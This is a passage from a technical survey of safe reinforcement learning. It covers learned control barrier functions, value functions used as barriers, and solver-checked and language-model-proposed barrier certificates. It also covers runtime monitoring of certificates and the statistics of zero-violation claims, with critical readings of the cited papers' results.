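With $\eta = 0.1$, $\nu = 1$, $c = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, the probability is at most 0.3. After 900 steps the bound reaches 1, which is true of any probability, so this kind of certificate is useful only for a limited number of steps unless $c$ is zero.

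The third condition is hard to check because it involves an average over next states, most of which the agent has never seen. Majumdar and colleagues use a Gaussian *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two states are. They write $B$ as a weighted sum of kernels centred on recorded states and choose the weights by regression on safe and unsafe labels. To estimate the expected next value of $B$ for a given state and action, they take a weighted sum of $B$ over recorded next states, with weights that depend on how similar the recorded states and actions are to the given ones. They add a safety margin to cover the estimation error, and this margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples.

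The algorithm, KBSE, refits $B$ at intervals while the policy learns. It also corrects actions using a local linear model fitted to the last 500 transitions. But the published pseudocode corrects an action only if the current state is already forbidden, so in the cart example it would start braking only once the cart was inside the wall.

So the agent commits many violations while it learns. The table lists these violations for all seven simulated tasks, along with the guaranteed probability that the agent stays safe for an episode.

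| Task | State variables | Training steps | Training violations | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 50,000 | 4,211 | 0.643 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 50,000 | 342 | 0.572 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 200,000 | 24 | 0.972 |
| Hopper | 11 | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0.958 |
| Walker | 17 | 600,000 | 7,289 | 0.915 |
| Ant | 27 | 600,000 | 105,113 | 0.729 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.872 |

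Majumdar and colleagues say that violations become much rarer late in training. This is clear for the inverted pendulum, where 90% of violations happened in the first 7% of training. On the pendulum and the mountain car, the first 90% of violations were spread over 82% of training, which is little better than a constant rate. The paper does not report training violations for the baselines, so we can't tell how many the barrier prevented.

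The number of violations also depends heavily on the safety rule. In a separate test, the hopper had 3,745 violations when its centre of mass had to stay above 0.8 metres, and none when the limit was 0.7.

On the larger tasks (hopper, walker, ant and humanoid), the final policies had no constraint violations in the test episodes and earned more reward than every Lagrangian-type baseline. The ant's reward was 5,820, compared with 1,404 for the best baseline. On the mountain car, the final policy violated the constraint more often than any baseline.

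The guarantees are less credible than the test results. A hopper episode can last 1,000 steps, so a safety probability of 0.958 requires $c$ to be at most $0.000042\,\nu$. Once a hopper can no longer avoid a fall, it soon hits the forbidden region, and $B$ can rise very little before then. $B$ would therefore have to be close to $\nu$ as soon as the fall becomes inevitable, but the regression labels those states as safe. The printed formula for $c$ may explain the discrepancy. It takes the minimum over states and the maximum over actions, but the theorem requires the reverse. If the code follows the printed formula, the probabilities in the table are not valid bounds.

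The stated confidence also looks too high. The error margin in the experiments matches the theorem's formula only with a base-10 logarithm, but the theorem requires a natural logarithm. With a natural logarithm, the same margin gives a confidence of about 99.3% instead of 99.999%.

### Reading a barrier off a value function

A reinforcement learning agent already learns a *value function* $V(s)$, the total future reward it can expect from state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\beta$ per step. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) show in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* that this function is a barrier when the agent is trained with the right reward.

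The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in an allowed state and 0 for a step that ends in a forbidden one, which also ends the episode. The best achievable value $V^*$ then depends only on how long the agent can stay out of trouble:

- From a state where some policy can stay safe forever, $V^* = 1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\beta)$.
- From an irrecoverable state where the agent can take at most $k$ more safe steps, $V^* = (1-\beta^k)/(1-\beta)$.
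- At a forbidden state, $V^* = 0$.

With $\beta = 0.99$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, every recoverable state of the cart has a value of 100. At $(1, -2)$, full braking buys five more safe steps, so the value is 4.9. There is a gap between the two groups if the number of safe steps left in an irrecoverable state has an upper limit $H$. For a cart with a top speed of 2 metres per second, $H$ is 20 steps and the highest irrecoverable value is 18.2. Any threshold $R$ above 18.2 and up to 100 separates the two groups, and

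$$h(s) = V^*(s) - R$$

is a control barrier function. It certifies every recoverable state, like a Hamilton-Jacobi value function.

A trained network only approximates $V^*$. Tan and colleagues prove that $h = V - R$ is still valid if the error is below some $\varepsilon$ at every state and $R$ is at least $\varepsilon$ away from both groups. For the cart with $R = 50$, the network could be wrong by up to 31 points out of 100. This limit is generous, but it also applies at states the agent has never visited, so nobody can check it by watching the agent. With an error of 31 points, the proof also allows $h$ to lose about three-quarters of its value in one step. Tan and colleagues' tests allowed a loss of only 10%, for which the theorem requires an error below 2.6 points.

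The barrier also works as a filter without a dynamics model. Many algorithms learn an action-value function $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. $Q$ therefore already includes the effect of the next step. The filter executes the proposed action if $Q(s,a) \ge R$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest $Q$.

### A good agent with a bad barrier

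Tan and colleagues trained such functions on the cart-pole for two million steps. They then sampled states and measured *validity*, the share of states at which the barrier conditions hold, and *coverage*, the share that the barrier certifies.

Tan and colleagues trained an agent with an ordinary network to balance a pole, and it earned an average return of 493 out of 500. But its value function met the barrier conditions at only 48% of the sampled states. When they used the value function to filter random actions, the pole stayed up for about nine steps on average. A policy can earn a high return while visiting only a small region of states, but a barrier has to be correct throughout the region where it is meant to apply.

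Tan and colleagues raised validity to 75% by restricting the network's output to between 0 and 100. Validity rose to nearly 100% when they also trained the network to output zero at sampled forbidden states, most of which the agent can never reach because the episode ends at the edge of the forbidden region. Starting episodes from more varied states increased coverage.

Even the best barrier didn't keep every episode of random actions safe. Tan and colleagues point out that their validity score is statistical evidence from samples, not a proof. An episode passes through many states, and the barrier can fail to protect it if the barrier's conditions don't hold at just one of them.

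They also expect an agent that learns this barrier from scratch to commit many violations. To reduce them, they suggest training the barrier first on an approximate dynamics model. So this method suits a simulator, or a second phase of training in which a finished barrier protects an agent learning something else.

### Why safe data are not enough

Learning from old data also avoids new violations. Tan and colleagues tried this on three simulated walking robots, using public datasets that they relabelled with the 0–1 safety reward. They then measured how long each barrier kept a robot upright under random actions. Without a barrier, the robots typically fell within 30 steps.

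Data from a random policy, rather than recordings of an expert, gave the best barrier on two of the three robots. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the test, in which the barrier has to detect danger in the states that random actions lead to. The random data also contain many falls, which are rare in data from a skilled walker. Learning from such data causes no new violations, but a robot already committed the recorded ones when the data were collected.

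The same difficulty affects any barrier learned from demonstrations. Suppose an expert always stops the cart a metre from the wall. The recordings contain no cart standing half a metre away, which is safe, and none at $(1, -2)$, where a crash is unavoidable. A learning program that treats every unfamiliar state as dangerous will certify only states like those the expert visited, while one that extrapolates may certify $(1, -2)$ as safe.

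Earlier methods usually avoided this problem by using extra information. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) write in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* that earlier methods for learning barriers from demonstrations needed the expert's actions, worked only offline, and required the user to specify a set of unsafe states in advance. Their method needs only the states the expert visited.

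It builds on *adversarial imitation learning*, in which one network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner tries to fool it. Vishwakarma and colleagues restrict the first network to functions of the form

$$q(s, s') = h(s') - h(s) + \alpha(h(s)),$$

which is non-negative exactly when the transition from $s$ to $s'$ satisfies the barrier condition. Training raises $q$ on the expert's transitions and lowers it on the learner's, and also pushes $h$ above zero at the expert's states and below zero at the learner's. The program thus treats everything the expert did as safe and everything the learner did as unsafe.

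The second assumption is false for much of the data. This does little harm early on, when the learner behaves badly. As the learner improves, more of its states are as safe as the expert's, but training still pushes $h$ down there. Limiting how steeply the network's output can change keeps the boundary from fitting too tightly around the demonstrations, because each demonstrated state then also certifies a small neighbourhood. The size of that neighbourhood is based on the assumption that the expert kept some distance from danger, rather than on a measurement of where danger begins.

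Vishwakarma and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated vehicle and on a real robot that had to drive around obstacles. It reduced collisions compared with standard imitation methods, and the barrier also responded to obstacles in places where the demonstrations had none. The vehicle still learned by driving, so it could collide during training, and the method doesn't prove that the resulting $h$ is valid. If the user knows some of the constraints, Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest taking the minimum of a handwritten barrier and the learned one, which excludes the known dangers even if the demonstrations don't cover them.

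Learned barriers are also appealing when a robot perceives its surroundings through sensors. Nobody can write a formula that computes the distance to a pedestrian from pixels, but recording whether the robot hit something is often easy. Tan and colleagues consider value functions especially suitable for such *perceptual* barriers, and cite earlier work in which a barrier over laser scans guided a robot through clutter. Other learned barriers need a model of how the sensor readings will change as the robot moves, whereas reinforcement learning can train on the readings directly. Tan and colleagues did not test this advantage, because their experiments used joint angles, positions and velocities.

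## Proposing a barrier and checking it

Most learned barriers come without a proof. One remedy is to separate the search for a barrier from its proof. A *proposer*, which may be an engineer, a neural network or a language model, suggests a candidate. A *checker* then either proves that the candidate meets the barrier conditions at every state or returns a *counterexample*, a state where it fails. The proposer repairs the candidate and submits it again. Researchers call this loop *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*.

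CRABS also searches for bad states but can miss some. A checker has to prove that there are none, so an unreliable proposer wastes time but doesn't make the machine unsafe.

### The loop on the cart

Take the linear high-order barrier on a ten-metre track, which certifies the states with $p \ge 0$ and $v \ge -\gamma_1 p$. The barrier is valid if the brakes are strong enough at all of these states. The checker tests this by looking for a state that satisfies

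$$0 \le p \le 10, \qquad v \ge -\gamma_1 p, \qquad -(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\,v - \gamma_1\gamma_2\,p > 1.$$

The left side of the last inequality is the braking the barrier requires, and the cart can deliver at most 1. Suppose the proposer starts with $\gamma_1 = 1$ and, after each failure, picks the largest $\gamma_1$ that repairs the latest counterexample. The loop could then run as follows.

| Round | $\gamma_1$ | Counterexample | Braking needed there |
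|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $p = 4$, $v = -4$ | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | $p = 9$, $v = -4.5$ | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.333 | $p = 10$, $v = -3.33$ | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.316 | none | – |

If the checker had returned the worst state first, at $p = 10$, one repair would have been enough.

The check tests only whether a barrier is valid. A candidate with $\gamma_1 = 0.01$ would also pass, although it limits the cart to one centimetre per second when it is one metre from the wall. The designer has to require a large certified set separately.

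### Solvers for formulas with real numbers

The cart's query can be answered by a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, a program that checks whether any values of the variables make a formula true. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the claim is proved. If it returns "satisfiable", it also provides a counterexample. If it runs out of time, the claim remains open.

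One solver, dReal, can also return *δ-satisfiable*, which means that a slightly loosened version of the query has a solution, though the exact query may have none. With $\gamma_1 = 0.316$, the cart needs braking of 0.9986 at $p = 10$, which is within the limit of 1. But if dReal loosens the limit to 0.99, it can return this answer even though the barrier is valid. A barrier that uses nearly all of the available braking is therefore hard to confirm with dReal.

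Solvers also differ in the functions they support. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-variable system with a cosine in its dynamics and no upper or lower limits on its variables. Z3 and Yices, two widely used solvers, don't support cosine. dReal does, but it needs finite limits on every variable. cvc5 timed out after 30 seconds. A proof by other means later showed that the candidate was valid.

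Giving the solvers more time rarely helps. Cao and colleagues proved 81 certificates valid with a combination of tools, then gave them to the solvers alone. The solvers proved 58 with 30 seconds per condition and 59 with 900 seconds.

The number of state variables matters too. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) tested FOSSIL 2.0, a tool that trains small neural networks as barriers and checks them with an SMT solver. The tool succeeded on 95.2% of systems with two variables, in 1.3 seconds on average. With five variables, the most tested, it succeeded on 24.3% and took 35 seconds. The failures include cases where the tool didn't find a good candidate, but Ren and Zhao attribute the decline to the difficulty of SMT-based refinement in higher dimensions.

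Researchers often loosen the conditions so that a solver can finish. They leave out a small region around the machine's resting point, replace a cosine with a polynomial, or accept "δ-satisfiable" as good enough. Cao and colleagues ran five earlier tools for barriers and Lyapunov functions on 51 systems. Together, the tools verified 19 systems by their own standards, but only 11 results held under the exact conditions. In four of the other eight, the solver had returned only "δ-satisfiable", and in the remaining four, the certificate failed a stricter recheck.

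### Bounds on a neural network

If $h$ is a large neural network, its formula is usually too long for an SMT solver. *Bound propagation* instead works through the network one layer at a time. It starts with a box of states, which gives a range for each input, and uses the ranges at each layer to compute ranges guaranteed to contain the next layer's outputs. If the resulting lower bound on the barrier condition's value is non-negative, the condition holds at every state in the box. Otherwise, the method splits the box and checks each part.

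The weakness of this method is that giving each variable its own range ignores how the variables are related. Suppose the program checks the cart's formula with $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 0.316$, starting with a single box containing positions from 0 to 10 and velocities from −3.16 to 0. It computes a braking requirement of up to 2.0 because it combines the highest speed with a position at the wall, a state outside the certified set. Near $(10, -3.16)$, where the barrier needs almost all of the braking, a box can be at most about 1.4 centimetres long before the computed requirement exceeds 1. With $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 0.3$, which leaves a tenth of the braking unused, the box can be over a metre long, so a small safety margin greatly reduces the computation needed for the check.

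Linear bound propagation reduces this problem by bounding each layer with linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. Cao and colleagues tested a method by Vertovec and colleagues that trains neural barriers and checks them this way. Given up to 40 minutes per system, it verified four of the eight systems it supports, and all four results held under the exact conditions. Vertovec and colleagues verify control barrier functions, whereas Cao and colleagues check one fixed policy.

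### Samples and a limit on how fast things change

Checking samples can also prove a claim about every state if there is a limit, called a *Lipschitz constant*, on how fast the checked quantity changes between them. For the cart with $\gamma_1 = 0.3$, the braking needed at the highest permitted speed rises by 0.09 per metre. It is at most 0.9 at the positions checked, which are one metre apart, and every other position is within half a metre of one of these. The braking needed therefore never exceeds $0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.945$, and the barrier is valid.

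*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to learn a barrier without a dynamics model. The data are single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The program connects the sampled states into triangles, assigns a value of $h$ to every corner, and interpolates linearly inside each triangle. The resulting function is *piecewise affine*, meaning it consists of flat pieces. Neural networks built from units of the form $\max(0, x)$ also compute piecewise affine functions.

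With the sign flipped to match the convention used here, every corner $x$ of triangle $i$ has to satisfy

$$h(x') > \gamma_i\, h(x) + b\,L\,c_i,$$

where $x'$ is the recorded next state. The last term covers the unsampled states inside the triangle. It multiplies the steepest slope of $h$ (at most $b$), the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics ($L$), and the largest distance between corners, including any difference in their actions ($c_i$). If the inequality holds at the corners, the barrier condition holds throughout the triangle. The guarantee is *deterministic*, meaning that it holds with certainty and not just with high probability.

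The program also chooses $\gamma_i \ge 0$ for each triangle. Where every corner is certified, setting $\gamma_i = 0$ requires only that the next state be certified with some margin. Where no corner is certified, $h$ is negative, so a large $\gamma_i$ makes the condition easy to meet. The problem isn't convex because the program has to find $\gamma_i$ and $h$ together. Strong and colleagues solve a series of convex approximations, first to find any valid barrier and then to enlarge its certified set.

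Tests of the method covered only systems with two state variables. The largest set of sampled states was a 101-by-101 grid, or 10,201 states. The system sampled on this grid needed 78 rounds of optimisation. Each round took between 1 and 110 seconds, so a run would take more than two hours if every round took 110 seconds. The certified set was larger than one from a standard model-based method. On a linear system with a control input, the certified set was close to the largest possible.

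A grid of the same spacing in five variables would have over ten billion states. The method can add samples only where necessary, but in the one test of this, it used 453 transitions on a system where a uniform grid had used 441. Building the triangles also gets difficult beyond about six variables, although Strong and colleagues cite newer algorithms that handle up to 17.

The error term excludes any set in which a boundary state can move only to another boundary state. The cart's stopping-distance set is one of these, because full braking keeps $h$ constant. The method would have to certify a smaller set.

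It also needs a Lipschitz constant at least as high as the true one. Strong and colleagues point to several ways to estimate it from data, but if the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Another problem for reinforcement learning is that the samples have to cover the region the user cares about, including its irrecoverable states, and some of the recorded steps may end outside that region. On a real machine, those steps would be safety violations during training.

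### Language models as proposers

Most of these methods restrict $h$ to a form that someone picked in advance. A language model can write a formula of any form, and the check doesn't rely on the model being right. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 100 systems. Ren and Zhao have since published their own version, as have Cao and colleagues.

| | Taheri and colleagues | Ren and Zhao | Cao and colleagues |
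|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 100, with 1 to 8 variables | 1,000, with 2 to 5 variables | 105, of which 25 have 5 or more variables |
| Checker | Samples, then SMT | Sum-of-squares program | SMT and a proof assistant |
| Feedback to the model | Violated conditions and counterexamples | None | Counterexamples and failed proofs |
| Success rate | 90% | 61.0% | 77.1% |
| One attempt by a language model | 41% | 61.0% | 60.0% |

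The success rates aren't comparable across columns, because the systems and the standards of proof differ.

In Taheri and colleagues' loop, the program first looks up a similar problem in a database of solved ones and gives it to the language model as an example. The model writes a barrier and, for each of the 68 systems that need one, a policy. The program tests the result on 5,000 sampled states and sends it to an SMT solver if it passes. If it fails, the next prompt includes the violated conditions and any counterexamples. The first two repairs change only the coefficients, and later ones change the form of the barrier. The loop allows five fresh starts with four repairs each, or 25 candidates.

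With Claude Sonnet 4, the loop solved 90 systems, compared with 41 for a single prompt. With ChatGPT-4o, it solved 46, compared with 17. Both models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to what current models could do. Of the 90 systems, 49 were solved on the first attempt, when the model's only help was the example from the database. The other 41 needed a repair or a fresh start. The single prompt had one attempt and the loop had up to 25, so the comparison doesn't show how much the counterexamples helped beyond the extra attempts.

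The ten unsolved systems had highly complex nonlinear dynamics, and some combined trigonometric and exponential terms. In some cases, the model never found a candidate that met all the conditions. In others, the solver timed out or returned an inconclusive result, which happened more often with larger systems. Taheri and colleagues also let the program replace difficult functions with polynomial approximations, so some of the proofs may apply to a slightly different system.

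Some of the systems are much easier to control than the cart. In one printed example, the dynamics shrink the distance from the origin by a factor of 100 at every step. Another has four state variables and four actions, each of which changes one variable directly and without limit. The barrier is then just a distance from the origin. The cart is harder because its brakes are limited and act on the position only through the velocity.

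### A model trained on barriers

Ren and Zhao fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to write a barrier in a single attempt. They had no large collection of solved problems to train on, so they generated one backwards. Their program picks a random polynomial $B$, which plays the role of $-h$, and then constructs dynamics that make it a valid barrier:

$$\dot x = -\nabla B(x) + S(x)\,\nabla B(x).$$

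The first term moves the system downhill on $B$. The matrix $S$ is skew-symmetric, so the second term moves the system without changing the value of $B$. The program places the starting region around the lowest point of $B$ and the forbidden region around a high point on the edge of the domain. It then rescales and shifts the coordinates to create more examples, bringing the total to 100,000.

At test time, a sum-of-squares program checks the model's formula. This check is a convex problem because $h$ is fixed. Ren and Zhao compared the model with FOSSIL 2.0 and with PENBMI, a solver that searches for the barrier and the proof together. The table gives their success rates and average times.

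| State variables | Language model | FOSSIL 2.0 | PENBMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6%, 0.5 s | 95.2%, 1.3 s | 54.8%, 1.3 s |
| 3 | 61.6%, 1.1 s | 73.9%, 4.1 s | 38.8%, 3.2 s |
| 4 | 50.8%, 1.7 s | 41.7%, 16.8 s | 24.8%, 38.3 s |
| 5 | 50.0%, 4.0 s | 24.3%, 35.0 s | 27.2%, 55.2 s |

Overall, the language model succeeded on 61.0% of the systems, FOSSIL 2.0 on 58.7% and PENBMI on 36.4%. The abstract claims a speedup of several orders of magnitude over traditional numerical methods, but the average times differ by a factor of about 13.

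The comparison also favours the language model because the same procedure generated the test systems and the training data. Every test system flows downhill on a hidden polynomial, a structure few real machines have, and the model was trained on 100,000 such systems. Ren and Zhao show one success on a three-variable system from the literature, which is too little to tell whether the skill transfers.

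### Adding a proof assistant

Cao and colleagues address the cases that SMT solvers leave open with LLM2Cert, a system that uses *Lean*, a program that checks every step of a written proof. A language model proposes the barrier and the policy, and LLM2Cert turns the barrier conditions into separate statements. SMT solvers attempt most of these first. For those still open, a language model writes a proof in Lean, and if Lean rejects it, the model receives the error message and tries again. If no proof succeeds, LLM2Cert generates a new candidate, up to five in total.

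In the example with the cosine, the candidate was $h = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and the policy was a simple formula. SMT solvers proved that the policy respects the action limits, that the starting states are certified and that the forbidden states are not. Lean was used to check that $h$ rises everywhere on the boundary. The first two attempts failed because of a wrong lemma name and a mismatched argument, but the third proved that $h$ rises there at a rate of at least 0.3.

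The 105 problems include stability proofs as well as barriers. LLM2Cert solved 81 of them in a 2.5-hour run. It would have solved 63 without feedback, 57 without Lean, and 60 without SMT solvers, so removing any one of these would lose about a fifth of the 105 problems. LLM2Cert solved 40 of the 51 systems that at least one of the five earlier tools supports, although the earlier tools solved two that it did not. It also solved eight of the ten systems on which Taheri and colleagues had failed.

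Lean and SMT solvers suit different problems. Of the 81 proven certificates, 41 were for polynomial systems. SMT solvers alone verified all 41, in 1.65 seconds each on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean alone verified 34 of those 40, taking more than ten minutes each. The model repaired 21 of 26 failed proofs when Cao and colleagues gave it a sorted error report, but only one when they told it just that the proof had failed.

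LLM2Cert solved 66 of the 80 systems from the literature but only 15 of the 25 that Cao and colleagues added, which have action limits, more variables or stronger coupling between variables.

### What the engineer still has to write

Language models can choose a form for $h$, tune its coefficients and, in LLM2Cert, do much of the proof, but they must be given written equations of motion, a set of starting states and a defined forbidden set. For the cart, those inputs take three lines, as does the barrier. Writing the equations for a walking robot is a large project in itself, and a robot that sees through a camera has no formula for its forbidden set. The loops also don't require the certified set to be large. Cao and colleagues say that they verify whatever set the proposed function describes.

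None of the three papers uses its certificates in a reinforcement-learning run, but a certificate proven for one fixed policy could still be useful during training. The proven policy supplies a suitable action at every certified state, so $h$ is also a control barrier function. A safety filter could use $h$ while a different policy learns, with the proven policy as the backup.

### When a certificate expires

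A barrier certificate can become invalid when the policy or the dynamics change, because both determine the next state. A control barrier function remains valid when the policy changes, but may not if the dynamics change, for example because the brakes wear.

Proving a new certificate after every policy update would take too long. CRABS makes 2,000 updates per epoch. In Cao and colleagues' tests, checking one finished certificate with the combined method took an average of 2.5 seconds for polynomial systems and 239 seconds for non-polynomial ones. At these speeds, 2,000 checks would take 83 minutes for polynomial systems and five and a half days for the others. The policies in those tests were also written formulas, which are easier to check than a trained network.

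### Testing a barrier on live data

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* uses a less demanding method: it monitors whether the barrier still fits the data. It uses a function $B$ like Majumdar and colleagues' kernel barrier, scaled so that forbidden states have values of at least 1. If the certificate is valid, the expected value of $B$ never rises from one step to the next. In a random system, $B$ itself will sometimes rise by chance, so the monitor has to distinguish chance rises from those caused by an invalid certificate.

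An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate doesn't work here. If the monitor ran such a test independently at each of 400 steps, it would almost certainly raise a false alarm somewhere. Instead, it bets against the certificate. It starts with one unit of play money and updates the amount at every step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(s_{t+1}) - B(s_t)]\bigr), \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

The stake $\lambda_t \ge 0$ must be fixed before the next state is known. With a stake of 5, a rise of 0.02 in $B$ increases the money by 10%, and an equal fall reduces it by 10%. If the certificate is valid, these bets can't make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the monitor raises an alarm at 20 units, and the false-alarm rate is at most 5% per episode however often it checks.

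The monitor sets its stake by dividing a sum of recent changes in $B$ by a sum of their squares, giving older changes less weight. The stake is zero if the recent trend is downward, and it never exceeds $1/B(s_t)$, so $M_t$ can't become negative. Always staking the maximum would make $M_t$ equal to $B(s_t)/B(s_0)$. That simpler monitor has the same guarantee, but if $B$ starts at 0.2, the alarm doesn't sound until $B$ reaches 4. Forbidden states can have values as low as 1, so the agent could enter one without setting off the alarm.

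In the tests, the monitor observed 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. With valid certificates, no starting state had a false-alarm rate above 0.9%. When extra noise from step 100 invalidated one certificate, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82.1% of starting states, compared with 18.1% for the simpler monitor.

An alarm means only that the certificate no longer fits the data. In the test with extra noise, a monitor set to wait longer before raising an alarm raised one in 47% of runs, yet no run left the safe region. On another system, whose certificate was invalid from the start, 42.9% of runs left the safe region. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%, just over half the original rate.

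The monitor was also tested on a robot arm controlled by a learned policy that follows camera images and written instructions. The tests injected faults such as rotated motion commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the monitor, and in 19 when it was stopped at the alarm. The monitor used a lower alarm threshold early in each of these runs, which weakens the guarantee. With $\alpha$ set to 10%, the bound on false alarms rises to about 27%, though no fault-free run raised an alarm. At the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. In some of the missed cases, it left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

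The paper leaves safe reinforcement learning to future work. Its method suits episodic training because it allows the barrier and the policy to change between episodes, but the 5% false-alarm limit applies to each episode separately. Over 10,000 training episodes, a valid barrier could therefore cause up to 500 false alarms on average. Spreading a single 5% limit evenly over all the episodes would raise the alarm threshold from 20 units to 200,000, so the monitor would need far more evidence to detect a barrier that had failed.

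## Judging a claim of zero violations during training

A claim of zero violations during training can be based on a proof, a count of violations, or both. A proof applies only under its assumptions about the dynamics, the action limits and the time step. Researchers who report a count choose what to count as a violation and when to start counting, and the total depends on both choices.

### Questions to ask about the count

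It helps to ask these questions in order, because the later ones matter only if the count itself is sound.

1. What counted as a violation? *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes a barrier filter that enforces limits on joint position, joint speed, torque and collisions. On a real Unitree H1 humanoid, a policy trained with a safe-RL method committed 10.04 violations per second, and the filter reduced this to 0.80. That is still 48 a minute. No humanoid falls 48 times a minute, so a paper that counted only falls would have reported a much smaller number. Limits can also be soft. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that their training method eliminates violations, but their results show violations in 0.22% of simulated training steps. They had let the filter exceed the limits at a penalty so that it always had a solution. With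 250 steps per episode, this is about one violating step every two episodes, compared with 67% to 83% of steps without the filter.

2. When did the counting begin? Yun and colleagues report safety rates only from test episodes after training. Other researchers start counting once they have a safe policy, which is reasonable if the reader will have one too.

3. Does the count include pretraining and tuning? CRABS started from a policy that had trained without protection, and nobody counted those violations. Tuning runs can also bias the result. If each run has a 30% chance of being free of violations, someone who tries ten settings has a 97% chance of finding at least one clean run to report.

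4. Did anyone check the states between time steps? Yang and colleagues, for example, enforce forward invariance only at the sampled times. Suppose the cart is one millimetre from the wall, moving towards it at 0.05 metres per second and braking fully. A tenth of a second later it is again one millimetre away, so both recorded states are allowed. Halfway through the step, it was a quarter of a millimetre inside the wall. A robot that covers 20 centimetres per step could pass through a 10-centimetre post without a single recorded violation. Kim asks authors to state whether their claim covers continuous time or only the samples.

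5. Did the filter stay on? When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed theirs after training, every policy violated the constraints. The return of their best filtered policy also fell from 214 to 31, out of a maximum of 250. With a correction penalty ten times as large, the average return stayed at 211 without the filter, but the violations still occurred.

6. Could the machine have stayed safe by stopping? If so, a count of zero is weak evidence about a machine that needs time to brake.

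### What a count of zero shows

Suppose each episode has the same unknown probability $p$ of a violation, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still plausible, set this equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

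This is a 95% upper bound. If the true probability were higher, the chance of seeing no violations would have been less than 5%.

After 10,000 clean episodes, the bound is 0.03% per episode. At that rate, there would still be about 300 violations in a million episodes. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean episodes. Kim notes that robot demonstrations typically use 10 to 100 trials. The bound is 3% after 100 clean trials. After 10, the approximation is inaccurate, and the exact equation gives 26%.

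The rule assumes independent episodes, but researchers often test one trained policy many times. Yun and colleagues ran 1,000 test episodes for each of ten random seeds, and all the episodes from one seed share the flaws of the same policy. On the quadrotor, 47.3% of the episodes for SAC with a small penalty were safe, but the 95% confidence interval for the average over the middle half of the seeds ran from 7.2% to 89.7%. If all 10,000 episodes had been independent, a 95% interval for the overall rate would have been about two percentage points wide.

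The right sample size therefore depends on the question. If ten policies each complete 1,000 episodes without a violation, the 0.03% bound applies to their average risk. The upper bound on the probability that the next training run produces an unsafe policy is 26%, because only ten runs have been observed. Luo and Ma ran CRABS four times on each task without a violation, so the upper bound on the probability of a violation in a fifth run is 53%.

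Episodes can even be identical, as when a noise-free policy restarts from the same state in a deterministic simulator, and a thousand identical episodes provide no more evidence than one.

The policy also changes during training. If the agent updates it after every episode, 10,000 clean episodes test 10,000 policies once each. The $3/n$ bound still holds for the average risk over the run, but the risk may vary widely between episodes. It could be zero for the first 9,900 episodes and almost 3% in each of the last 100, once the agent has learned that driving close to the wall earns more reward. The bound also doesn't cover the policy produced by the last update, because it hasn't run yet.

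### Guarantees from sampled trajectories

A more elaborate version of this calculation also gives some information about where a policy is safe. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026), an extended abstract from the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, fits barriers to sampled trajectories of a fixed policy. It labels whole trajectories as safe or unsafe instead of single states, so the safety rule can cover quantities such as a vehicle's average speed, which can't be determined from a single state.

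The longer version, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, describes the training procedure. The policy learns from images for 100,000 episodes. Meanwhile, a network called a *variational autoencoder* learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers that describes the agent's state. The program then samples 1,000 trajectories and fits two linear functions of those numbers, one marking a strict safe region and the other a generous one. States between the two regions are doubtful, so the agent trains for another 100,000 episodes from starting states that tend to lead to them.

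The bound comes from a theorem about optimisation with sampled constraints. Suppose $k$ of the $N$ trajectories break the rule and the barrier has $d$ adjustable parameters. Then the violation probability is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, if

$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta.$$

With no violations and one parameter, this reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta$, which is the $3/n$ rule when $\delta$ is 5%. More parameters weaken the bound, because the same trajectories must be used both to fit the barrier and to test it. A linear barrier over ten numbers has eleven parameters, which raises the bound for zero violations from $3/n$ to about $17/n$.

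The table gives lower and upper bounds on the violation probability, at a stated confidence of 99.9%. The last column covers agents that spent the second phase on ordinary training.

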